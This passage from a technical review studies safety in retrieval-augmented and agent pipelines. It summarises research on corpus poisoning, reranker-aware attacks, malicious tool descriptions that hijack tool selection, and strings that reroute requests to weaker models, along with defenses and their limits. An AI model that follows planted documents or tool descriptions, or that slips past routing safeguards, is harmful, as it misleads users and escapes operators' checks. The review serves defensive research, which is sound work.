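The answer depends on what the collection contains. Removing the harmful guides from AdvBench-IR would remove the main cause of the harmful answers, but Wikipedia has much less harmful material to remove. In the test by An and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe document sets and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. Because only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, the overall rate was about 9.2%. If a perfect filter replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, and the model then gave unsafe answers at its usual rate for safe sets, the overall rate would fall only to 7.9%, compared with 0.3% without retrieval.

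The web pages that Nawal and colleagues collected lie somewhere in between. Pages that provided the requested material raised the average score by 1.11 points, and opposing pages raised it by 0.45. Replacing the first kind with the second would therefore remove about 60% of the added harm, a worthwhile but incomplete reduction.

Real filters have helped less in tests. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2026) tested search agents, which are language models that write their own search queries and may search several times before answering. Removing unsafe documents from the search results of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B reduced its harmful answers only from 36.3% to 35.2% on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Blocking unsafe search queries reduced them to 31.1%. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou et al., 2026) got better results using a larger guard model on two agents. On the two test sets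 with mostly plain harmful requests, its document filter removed 15% to 59% of the harm that the search setup had added. The *SafeSearch* agents searched only Wikipedia, which gives a filter few unsafe documents to remove, so the test probably understates the value of filtering a more dangerous collection.

Filters also have trouble recognizing harmful pages. When Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 only the page, it flagged 39.4% of those that provided the requested material. When they gave it the harmful request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral request for a summary, the rate fell to 35.0%. The danger is thus much easier to detect from the request than from the page. This favors a check that examines the query and document together, as a reranker does, over a one-time scan of the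 collection. However, they tested a guard classifier, not a reranker.

When a request is harmful, any document relevant enough to retrieve may also weaken the generator's refusal. The retriever can't avoid this by choosing better documents, because its purpose is to find relevant ones. The alternative is to return nothing, which requires some component to recognize the request as harmful before the search.

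### Training the generator to handle retrieval

Perhaps the generator has had the wrong training. An and colleagues point out that developers design safety training mainly for models without retrieval, and they suggest adding training for RAG. This is the best argument for leaving the retriever unchanged, and there is some evidence that such training can work.

Zhan and colleagues found that running Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent raised its rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests from 14.3% to 27.3%. Further training to answer factual questions by searching raised the rate to 36.3%. When they repeated this training with 12,204 harmful prompts mixed in, the rate was 3.3%, lower than that of the model without search. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was 54.9% with either kind of training.

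The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and learns from a score for each. An unsafe answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is. A safe search query scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −3.5, but these scores are weighted by 0.01, so they are small compared with the score for the answer. Even so, without them the harmful rate on StrongREJECT was 9.5% instead of 3.3%.

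Zhan and colleagues summarize the result as a reduction in harmfulness of over 70%. The 7-billion-parameter model's reduction was between 79% and 91% on all three test sets. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the harmfulness rate on prompts written to get around refusals fell only from 88.6% to 48.9%.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the agent searching less often. It ran a search for 68.6% of the StrongREJECT requests before the safety training and for 4.9% afterward. In a simpler RAG pipeline, the retriever runs before the generator, so the generator can't skip the search. The results may therefore not carry over to the many products that always retrieve.

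Shen and colleagues trained agents to correct individual steps. Their program searches for sequences of innocent-looking searches that end in a harmful answer, finds the first risky step and pairs it with a safer one, which the model then learns to prefer. On average across two models and three test sets, the trained agents' rate of harmful answers was 16.3%, compared with 39.7% for the untrained agents and 22.4% for the method of Zhan and colleagues.

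In this comparison, the effect of such training also depended heavily on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method of Zhan and colleagues reduced the average only from 27.3% to 24.8%, and it raised the StrongREJECT rate from 10.2% to 19.8%. With the newer method, the StrongREJECT rate was 5.8%, still slightly above the 4.8% for the same model without search.

Training a model to search well can also make its search queries less safe, and a developer who checks only whether it refuses harmful requests in conversation can miss this. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with rewards for correct answers to factual questions. Afterward, the models refused plain harmful requests about as often as before. But when a search came before the model had a chance to refuse, the safety of its search queries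 was up to 68.6% lower than in the original models. Adding a penalty during training restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy or requiring more training data.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from small open models, many of them from the Qwen2.5 family, which seems unusually sensitive to relevant documents. Using a larger model may not be enough to solve the problem. In one example from *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), QwQ-32B refused a request and offered psychological support, while WebThinker, an agent that researches and writes reports, produced a report with actionable advice.

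Commercial models have usually done better. In the test by An and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed with safe documents, but GPT-4o's unsafe answers roughly tripled. Nawal and colleagues found that, excluding requests for copyrighted text, opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1 point. The increases for two Gemini Flash models were 0.39 and 0.61, similar to the average for the small open models. The timing of the search also mattered for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which complied with 11.7% of harmful requests when the request triggered the search and 4.3% when the search came first.

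All of these models are at least a generation old. A more recent test, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), included GPT-5.2 and found that putting a model inside an agent can make it safer. It used an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. On its own, GPT-5.2 refused 10% of the requests, and the attack succeeded on 56%. Inside the chemistry agent CACTUS, GPT-5.2 refused 40%, and the attack succeeded on 36%. These figures come from a single run with 50 requests, and an agent that calls scientific tools differs from a generator that reads retrieved documents.

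No published results appear to compare the leading models of late 2026 with and without retrieval on harmful questions. Providers' rules may be one reason. *RAG-Safety-Bench* left out commercial models because its questions would have violated their terms of service, and it asks researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

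## How far do planted documents get through retrieval and ranking?

Many planted documents never reach the generator, but the best existing attacks still succeed about half the time in a full pipeline. Attacks designed to account for the reranker have succeeded about 90% of the time. In corpus poisoning, a planted document must pass through the retriever and the reranker to reach the generator, so these components could stop it, although they weren't trained to.

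### Two conditions

For an attack to succeed, the retriever must return the planted document for the attacker's chosen question, and the document must then change the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. If planted documents reach the generator for 80% of the chosen questions and change the answer in half of those cases, the attack success rate is 40%. The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeated the question would be easy to retrieve but would give the generator no false answer.

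In one study, an attack that planted five texts per question succeeded for about 90% of questions. The rate was 97% on NaturalQuestions, which had a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts. The attacker could not read the collection, query the generator or use the retriever. A second version assumes access to the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a product uses a public embedding model.

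The attacker needed to know the question in advance and have a way to add text to the collection. If the collection comes from Wikipedia, editing a page may be enough, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. A company's private files are harder to reach. Changing what the assistant tells employees about vacation days would require saving a forged policy where the assistant searches, which usually takes an insider.

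Planting five texts helps an attacker because they can crowd out the correct ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the right answer. The planted texts don't have to be a majority of everything retrieved, because many retrieved documents don't contain the answer. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, put one planted document among five retrieved ones, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the attacker's answer to 41% of NQ questions. With two planted documents, the rate was 52%.

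Newer generators can also pass on harmful instructions from planted documents. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) gave five models prompts that already contained planted documents with harmful instructions, such as how to disable a login check. GPT-5.3 passed on such instructions in 46.7% of cases and Llama 4 in 93.3%, though there were only 15 cases per model.

### Why similarity search is exposed

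An attacker who can guess the question can write a document to match it. If the genuine leave policy has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with an employee's question and a forged one has 0.96, the forgery ranks first, because the score doesn't depend on who wrote the document or whether anyone approved it.

A similarity cutoff would not separate planted documents from clean ones. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared clean and planted documents retrieved for the same questions and found that many pairs had medium to high similarity to each other.

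In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 623 queries across two collections of scientific and medical texts. For each query, they added five documents aimed at it, which made up 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection. With BGE-small, a compact embedding model, at least one planted document reached the top ten results for every query. When the documents also carried unrelated instructions, this happened for 100% of queries on one collection and 98.8% on the other.

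The ranking of genuine documents also got worse. On the scientific collection, a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.713 to 0.269.

An attacker may not need the whole question. Sung and colleagues tested a retriever that combined keywords with an older vector method, using only two randomly chosen words from each of 162 longer queries. A planted document still reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries, and for 89.5% when they used four words. The collections had only about 3,600 and 5,200 documents, so planted documents faced less competition than they would in a large index. The study measured only retrieval, the first condition, and not whether attacks succeeded.

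### Seven attacks on a three-stage pipeline

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed altered documents through a complete pipeline. They used Amazon product data and imagined a seller who alters a product description so that an AI shopping assistant will recommend the product. Earlier tests had given the altered description directly to the generator, and the strongest attacks succeeded about 80% of the time.

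Here, a retriever using either keyword search or an embedding model first returned ten products. A reranker built on the language model Qwen3-8B reordered them and passed the top five to a generator, also Qwen3-8B, which recommended three. For each retriever, the researchers took 200 queries and altered the product that had ranked tenth before the attack and, in separate runs, the one that had ranked sixth. An attack succeeded if the generator recommended the altered product.

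The study tested seven attacks. One adds a fixed command to the product's description, and three use a language model to write and refine persuasive text. The other three are gradient-based, meaning they use the target model's internal calculations to choose strings of text that should raise the product's chances.

The first experiment kept the ten retrieved products fixed and added only the reranker. This raised the attackers' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points compared with giving the generator the products in their original order. Passing on only the top five after reranking lowered the rate by 4.6 points, which was still about 12 points higher than with no reranker.

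Reordering alone raised success by an average of 25.5 points for the command and the three model-written attacks, but by only 4.5 points for the gradient-based ones. The cut to five products hurt TAP, one of the model-written attacks, the most because its product often ranked between sixth and tenth. TAP's success rate ended up 5.8 points below its rate without a reranker.

The second experiment put the altered descriptions back into the searchable collection and ran every stage. About a fifth of them failed to reach the top ten, often because the added text made them match the query less well. The table gives percentages for products that originally ranked tenth, averaged over the two retrievers. For the last column, the retrieved products were held fixed, but the reranker and the cut to five still applied.

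| Attack | Retrieved in top ten | Reranked into top five | Recommended, full pipeline | Recommended, retrieval fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command (IOA) | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| Model-written (CORE-review) | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| Model-written (CORE-reason) | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Model-written (TAP) | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| Gradient-based (SRP) | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
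| Gradient-based (RAF) | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient-based (STS) | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The fixed command is the clearest case of filtering by the retriever. It strongly influenced the reranker, but it made the description harder to retrieve, and its success rate fell by about two thirds in the full pipeline. The model-written descriptions stayed relevant to the query, and their success rates fell much less. CORE-reason even did better in the full pipeline, because its text matched the query so closely that the retriever ranked the product higher.

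The three gradient-based attacks that Yin and colleagues tested succeeded for only about 1% to 2% of queries even when the generator received the altered products directly, in tenth place and with no reranker. In the full pipeline, all three succeeded for 2% or less. They conclude that gradient-based attacks collapse before they reach the generator, but the earlier stages had few successful attacks to stop.

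How much protection retrieval provides also depends on a document's original rank. For products that originally ranked sixth, the average attack success rate was about 33% both when retrieval was held fixed and in the full pipeline. A document that is already fairly relevant can still be a good match after some tampering. So the paper's main claim, that earlier tests overstated the danger, holds only for documents that originally ranked lower.

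The experiment used one language model as both reranker and generator, and the researchers chose that model partly because it was known to be vulnerable. A real shop would also have ratings and sales figures to draw on, which might make planted documents less effective.

### Attacks redesigned for the reranker

Other experiments initially found much stronger filtering. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG against six generators on NQ. With only a retriever in front of the generator, the attack succeeded for 86% to 93% of questions. Also splitting the documents into short chunks and adding a reranker reduced the rate to between 12% and 15%.

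The improvement can't all be attributed to the reranker, because reranking and chunking were introduced together. Splitting a planted document may separate the part that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer, so that neither chunk works alone.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, come closer to isolating the reranker's effect. On NQ, with Llama3-8B as the generator, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 72.6% of questions without a reranker and for 32% to 35% with either of two small rerankers trained only on harmless data. However, the paper describes adding the question to every candidate before reranking, so that a planted document gains nothing from repeating it. A reranker without this step might filter out fewer planted documents.

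Nie and colleagues then designed a new attack that targets both the retriever and the reranker and accounts for different ways of splitting the text. It succeeded for 89% to 96% of questions across three datasets and six generators, roughly what older attacks achieve without a reranker. The attacker had no access to the parameters of the victim's models and used similar public models. Four published defenses lowered the success rate only to 65% to 86%.

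The attack's success depended heavily on the part that targets the reranker. Without it, the success rate on NQ fell to 56%. Nie and colleagues call this part the most important, but in their results, removing a different part lowered the rate further, to 43%. Yang, Liang and colleagues also report that their redesigned attack works against pipelines with a reranker, even with one planted document.

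The low success rates therefore came from attackers who had not planned for a reranker. An attacker can expect most products that search a large collection to have one, and can test a document on a suitable public reranker before planting it.

### Filter or amplifier

A reranker can filter out documents that match the question clumsily, because it can detect that a passage is incoherent or doesn't answer the question. In tests by Yang, Liang and colleagues, documents with a planted instruction succeeded for 67.2% of questions without a reranker and for less than 5% with one. The success rate of an attack labeled "disinformation" fell much less, from 37.0% to between 28% and 30%.

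The difference arises because a fluent passage that gives a direct but false answer has the features a relevance model should reward. A reranker would have to detect that the answer is false to rank the passage lower, and rerankers did poorly at this in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

Planted commands sank in the ranking in the study by Yang, Liang and colleagues. Yin and colleagues found the opposite. With retrieval held constant, their fixed command lifted a product from tenth place to about fourth on average. The type of reranker may explain the difference. Yang, Liang and colleagues used small models that output only a relevance score and were never trained to follow instructions. Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a chat model with a ranking prompt, which may treat a command inside a product description as part of its task. The attacks and collections also differed, so this explanation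 needs a direct test. If it is right, a company that replaces a small reranker with a language model to get better results could open a new route for attackers.

A document's position in the input adds to the amplification. Yin and colleagues tested the same altered products in sixth and tenth place. The reranker promoted them more often from tenth place, while the generator recommended them more often from sixth. A reranker can therefore move a document up from a position where the generator would have been less likely to recommend it.

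### Defenses inside ranking

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) adds a defense to the ranking step. The method is based on the idea that an artificially optimized text often owes its high similarity score to a few fragile features. It makes small random changes, such as hiding some of the words, and calculates each time how the score would respond if a small set of the retriever's parameters changed. Each calculation produces a gradient, a list of numbers with a direction. For an ordinary passage, the gradients should mostly point the same way.

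The method measures how well the gradients agree by dividing the length of their average by the square root of their average squared length. The first penalty is the negative logarithm of this agreement. If two gradients are both (1, 0), their agreement is 1 and the penalty is 0. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71, so the agreement is about 0.71 and the penalty is about 0.35. A second penalty rises when some gradients lie far from the average. The method subtracts both penalties from the similarity score and gives them more weight for passages that score high.

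Across three datasets, the attacks succeeded for 76% to 91% of questions without a defense. With ProGRank, the success rate was zero when scored by a judge model and at most 3.3% on average when scored by a simple text match. Attacks adapted to evade ProGRank succeeded for only 1.6% to 3.4% of questions when scored by the judge model.

But all the attacks in the main test, including the version of PoisonedRAG, used automated token optimization, which produces the kind of text the method was designed for. Fluent model-written documents, which survived best in the shopping test, may have no fragile features to detect. Each query had only 50 clean passages to rank, and an answer took about 4.7 seconds. Without any attack, the method had a mixed effect on answer quality, measured from 0 to 1. Scores fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, but rose from 0.175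 to 0.225 on NQ.

The evidence for simpler changes to the search is weaker. Thornton tested 50 attacks that each needed the retriever to return two planted documents together. Adding keyword search to vector search reduced the share that achieved this from 38% to 0%. The share rose to between 20% and 44% when the attacker targeted both kinds of search, although that test used a much smaller sample of the collection. On a second collection, drawn from Wikipedia, the retriever returned both documents in every trial, with or without keyword search. Thornton counts those attacks as failures because the documents also turned up for harmless queries, where someone might notice them.

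A filter can also reject documents that contain too many of the query's words. Sung and colleagues found that a strict version removed every planted document that used the full query. It also halved ranking quality for clean searches on the medical collection, from 0.267 to 0.134, because good documents often share the query's words. Attackers who used only four words from the query still got a document into the top ten for 22% of queries on the medical collection and 78% on the other. Reranking for variety, which favors documents that differ from one another, kept out no more planted documents than ordinary ranking.

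### Defenses just before the answer

Two other defenses act after ranking. In a normal generator, each document in the prompt can affect how the model represents the documents that follow it. Dekel and colleagues blocked this influence between retrieved documents but still let the question and the answer draw on all of them. With one planted document among five, the attack success rate for the Llama model on NQ fell from 41% to 17%, and the share of correct answers rose from 33% to 37%. With two planted documents, the attack success rate fell less, from 52% to 39%.

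Dekel and colleagues tested the defense against two adaptive attackers, one that could read the other retrieved documents and one that could revise the planted text after seeing the system's answer. The defense did better than ordinary attention against both, though the researchers acknowledge that other adaptive attacks are possible. It requires control over the generator's internals, so a company that rents a model through an online service can't add it. It also made answers less accurate when there was no attack, but a short round of additional training recovered the loss.

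The second defense is a guard classifier that checks each document for signs of tampering. Yin and colleagues first tested three existing guards, and none recognized more than a few of the seven attacks. The two most effective attacks got past all three almost every time. They then trained one of the guards, a small model from Meta, on examples from 104 queries. In their introduction, they report an F1 score of 97.3%, which combines the share of attacks the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Their detailed results give 96.9% for a test with equal numbers of altered and clean documents.

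In a realistic pipeline, most documents are clean. When only about one document in ten was altered, the guard's F1 score fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the documents it flagged were clean. For 1,000 documents, 100 of them altered, these figures imply that the guard would catch about 95 altered documents and wrongly flag about 39 of the 900 clean ones. Dropping a few clean products may be acceptable in a shop, but it is less acceptable when a dropped document is the only one that answers the question.

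More importantly, the guard was trained and tested on the same seven attacks, with different queries, and was never tested against an attacker who adapted to it. The result shows that these attacks leave recognizable traces, but an attacker with access to the guard could rewrite a document until it passed.

### From accidental to deliberate protection

Ordinary retrievers and rerankers filter out some planted documents as a side effect of searching for relevance. They remove documents that tampering has made less relevant, but they do little against a false document that looks like a good answer. A builder who counts this filtering as a safeguard would have to test it again, with attacks aimed at the new setup, after every change to the embedding model, chunk size or reranker, because any of these changes could weaken it.

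A deliberate defense could instead use information that the attacker can't write into the document. Yin and colleagues mention ratings, reviews and past sales as signals that a seller can't easily forge. For company files, the equivalent would be records of who added the document, when, and whether anyone approved it. The retriever or reranker could use these records to exclude a forged leave policy however closely it matched the question. It could also limit how many results come from one contributor, making it harder for a single attacker to fill the top five. Both measures need reliable records, but neither requires the component to detect false content.

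This would not help if the attacker altered a source the system already trusts. A false sentence added to the real leave policy would carry the right author, location and approval record unless the company checked each change. To stop that attack, the company would have to control who can edit the file, before the retriever processes it.

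## Should tool routers and model routers make safety decisions?

Routers can make some safety decisions, mainly those that depend on facts known before work starts, such as who the user is and which tools the operator has approved. They usually receive only the request, so they are poorly suited to predicting whether a task will end in harm.

A router's mistakes can still matter more than a retriever's. When a retriever makes a mistake, the generator gets a bad document, which it may ignore. A tool router determines what the system can do outside the conversation, and a model router determines which model handles a request, and therefore which refusal training applies. If the router picks a model that rarely refuses, having a well-trained model elsewhere in the pipeline doesn't help.

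### How a tool router can be misled

An agent with thousands of tools can't fit all their descriptions into one prompt, so it usually chooses a tool in two steps, which *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes. First, a retriever compares the request with each tool's document (its name, purpose and technical details) and returns the closest matches. Then a language model picks one tool from this shortlist. For the employee who wants Friday off, the shortlist might hold five calendar tools.

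Tool makers write the documents that describe their tools, so tool selection has the same weakness as retrieval from an open collection. Shi and colleagues' ToolHijacker attack adds one malicious tool to the library, with a description written so that the agent will choose it for a particular task. The attacker knows the task but not the users' wording, and has no access to the library's other tools, the retriever or the language model.

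The tests covered seven tasks on each of two tool collections, with 100 phrasings per task. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.43% of the time on MetaTool, which has 199 genuine tools, and 85.14% of the time on ToolBench, which has 9,650. Without an attack, it chose a correct tool at least 98% of the time on both. Across eight language models and two versions of the attack, the lowest success rate was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku on ToolBench.

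Descriptions that only ordered the model to choose the tool did much worse, with success rates of 0.43% to 32.14% against GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the retrieval step, which seldom returned such descriptions. The fixed command in the shopping pipeline that Yin and colleagues tested failed for the same reason.

The ToolHijacker study also tested five defenses. The detection tests used only seven malicious documents per collection for each version of the attack.

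| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model to follow instructions only from the trusted part of the prompt | Model chose the malicious tool 93% to 100% of the time |
| SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions | Model chose the malicious tool 87% to 97% of the time |
| Known-answer detection | Checks whether a model can still follow a test instruction placed before the text | Missed every malicious document |
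| Perplexity | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | Missed at least six of seven |
| Windowed perplexity | Does the same for short stretches of text | Missed four to seven of seven |

On ToolBench, the last defense wrongly flagged 2.99% of genuine tools, or about 289, while catching at most two of the seven malicious ones.

StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions that appear in data, but the malicious tool descriptions mostly contained no obvious instructions. They described a tool that seemed to suit the task, and a model can't choose a tool if it ignores tool descriptions.

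All eight language models are now old, and the tests measured only whether the agent selected the malicious tool. The attack also needs a tool library that outsiders can add to, so a company that offers its assistant ten tools it has reviewed is not exposed unless one of them changes later. Shi and colleagues cite work showing that a tool connected through the model context protocol, a common standard for linking tools to agents, can change its description after the agent has approved it. Approval should therefore cover a fixed version of the tool and its description, and each change should require a new review.

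### When the cheaper model is the less safe one

Most model routers exist to save money. A common design, RouteLLM, estimates the probability that a strong, expensive model would give a better answer than a weak, cheap one. Its routers learned from about 80,000 comparisons in which people chose between two models' answers, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. The routing formula has no term for safety and sends the request to the strong model if the estimated probability is at least α, a threshold the operator sets, and otherwise to the weak model.

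Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock on 50 harmful requests, both in plain form and rewritten with two methods for getting around refusals. The table compares these requests with simple arithmetic problems.

| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model (%) | Simple math sent to the stronger model (%) |
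|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4.0 | 100 |
| BERT classifier | 8.0 | 98 |
| Language model (Llama 3 8B) | 48.0 | 100 |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50 |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3 | 70 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10.0 | 64 |

For the open routers, the weak model was Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful request. The strong model, GPT-4o, blocked all the plain harmful requests but complied with 60% of those rewritten with the more effective method. If the matrix-factorization router treated plain harmful requests like the other harmful requests, adding it would have raised their success rate from 0% to about 96%, while arithmetic questions went to GPT-4o.

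Not every router did this. The one built on a language model was close to random, and Bedrock's router for Meta models, which chose between Llama 3 8B and 70B, sent most harmful requests to the stronger model. Sending a request to the weaker model isn't always dangerous either. When An and colleagues tested these two Llama models on harmful questions without documents, the 8B model gave slightly fewer unsafe answers. The danger comes from sending harmful requests to the model with weaker safeguards, which isn't necessarily the cheaper one.

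Some routers learn to send harmful requests to the weak model, possibly because they are trained on people's votes. When the strong model refuses a harmful request and the weak one complies, the person who asked may well vote for the weak one. A router trained on such votes would learn that the strong model tends to lose on harmful requests. Kassem and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Figures in *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. The matrix-factorization router's median predicted probability that the strong model would give the better answer was 0.24 for exam questions and 0.10 for harmful prompts. An operator who set α at 0.24 to split the exam questions evenly would therefore send most of the harmful prompts to the weak model. The router built on a language model showed no clear gap, which fits its near-random result in the other study.

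### Attacks on the routing decision

A user can also try to change the router's decision. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, use "control plane integrity" to mean a system's ability to keep hostile inputs from changing which models it uses. They found that adding a short, specially chosen string to almost any request made routers send it to the strong model. The attack also worked on routers whose internals the attacker didn't know, including commercial ones, and it could evade a filter for improbable text. Telling the router to treat the request as complex did not work well.

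An attack that sends queries to the stronger model raises the operator's bill or gets the user a better model than she paid for. It could also make a harmful request less likely to succeed, since the stronger model may refuse more often. Shafran and colleagues did not study the use of such attacks to evade safety checks, which they left for later work.

Zhang and colleagues also cover the opposite direction, which they call safety bypass. They cite a report that a short request for a quick reply led GPT-5's router to pass a harmful question to a less secure model. In their tests of four routers, attacks that raised costs were the most successful. For 250 harmful prompts, they list scores of 10.4 for GPT-4o and 76 for the weak model Mixtral, apparently the percentages that drew a harmful answer. If so, a router that split these prompts evenly and at random between the two models would let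 about 43% succeed, and an attacker who could always reach Mixtral would raise that to 76%.

Their defense is a detector placed before the router, which compares each request with a few known normal ones and blocks it if most comparisons suggest manipulation. It caught all the existing attacks they tried and wrongly flagged under 2.5% of normal requests on average. But it doesn't help when a harmful request reaches the weak model without any manipulation of the router. With three of the five routers Kassem and colleagues tested, at least 90% of harmful requests did. A more basic remedy is to admit a model to the pool only if it meets a minimum standard of safety on its own. A routing mistake would then waste money or lower the quality of the answer, but a harmful request would still reach a model that refuses it.

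### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

A router can also be designed for safety. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's stated reason was that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

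Later that month, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was running a test. His statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, described a broader trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics". The router decided message by message and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Users objected that ChatGPT switched models for too many kinds of messages and did so without telling them. The Decoder reported that harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's persona often triggered the switch without notice. Some users found this patronizing. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a message had to be to trigger the switch.

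False alarms are hard to avoid when the messages a router must detect are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a router detected 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 1% of other messages. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 9,995, so about 96% of its switches to another model would be mistakes. These error rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its system to a test for a rare disease. A false alarm does little damage if the other model is just as helpful, which is an advantage of redirection over refusal, but users who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner did not regard the models as interchangeable.

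Improving the default model soon removed much of the need to switch away from it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on October 3, 2025 made GPT-5 Instant, a faster model without extended reasoning, as good as the reasoning model on these conversations. The router then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

It is unclear whether the routing still runs. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its release notes through August list no further change to this routing. A later OpenAI help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, explains how users choose a model and a thinking level but doesn't mention sensitive conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan to reasoning models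 for difficult questions. That doesn't settle what happens to sensitive ones.

OpenAI's more recent work puts the safeguard in the answering model and gives it more context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary unless read alongside earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation. A separate model now writes short safety summaries of those signs, and ChatGPT uses them when they are relevant to a serious risk. In internal tests spanning several conversations, this improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A router that judged one message without this history would miss some of these cases, however accurate its classifier.

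### From silent switching to a visible choice

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used routing to limit the help available to suspected hackers, whereas ChatGPT's router sent distressed users to a model that would respond to them better. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that classifiers monitored conversations for suspicious cybersecurity activity and rerouted flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, Codex could reroute all requests from that account.

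Ordinary development work also triggered the classifiers, and Vaughan cites dozens of user reports of this. A defender testing her own server may type the same commands as an intruder, so the text often doesn't show which of them is typing. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledged that the monitors could affect legitimate security work. Users could regain access by verifying their identity, which gave the system information that wasn't in the request.

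OpenAI's notices about rerouting improved over time. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* said that OpenAI still planned to tell users when it had rerouted them. By April 2026, Codex displayed a notice. A later OpenAI help page for GPT-5.6 describes an extra check that users can see, with the option to retry on a faster, less capable model, and says that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". According to OpenAI's developer documentation, developers who use the models through its API may instead lose access and receive an error code. Their software can at least detect the error, whereas a silent switch might look like a sudden drop in quality.

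### Does safety routing beat one good model?

A safety router makes a pipeline more complicated, so it should produce less harm than always using the best single model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that whether a router does so depends on how the evaluator picks that single model.

Suppose an operator has two models. On past requests, model A gave harmful answers 10% of the time and model B 15%, so she would choose A. On a new kind of request, A's rate is 20% and B's is 12%. A router that gives harmful answers 16% of the time does better than A, the model she would have used. But if an evaluator picks the best single model after seeing the new results, the router is compared with B and appears to have failed. The operator could not have known to choose B without those results.

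Bhatti and Vaddina measured the size of this error using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. Their router used the text of a request to predict how likely each model was to answer harmfully, then picked the model with the lowest predicted risk. They tested it on categories of harm that were missing from its training data. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers for different numbers of available models.

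| Models to choose from | Best single model, chosen from the test results | Best single model, chosen from the training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 13.9 |
| 44 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

In every row, the router does worse than the model chosen with hindsight but better than the fairly chosen one. The 0.0 shows how unrealistic the hindsight choice is. In each test round, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, but even the safest model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of all the requests.

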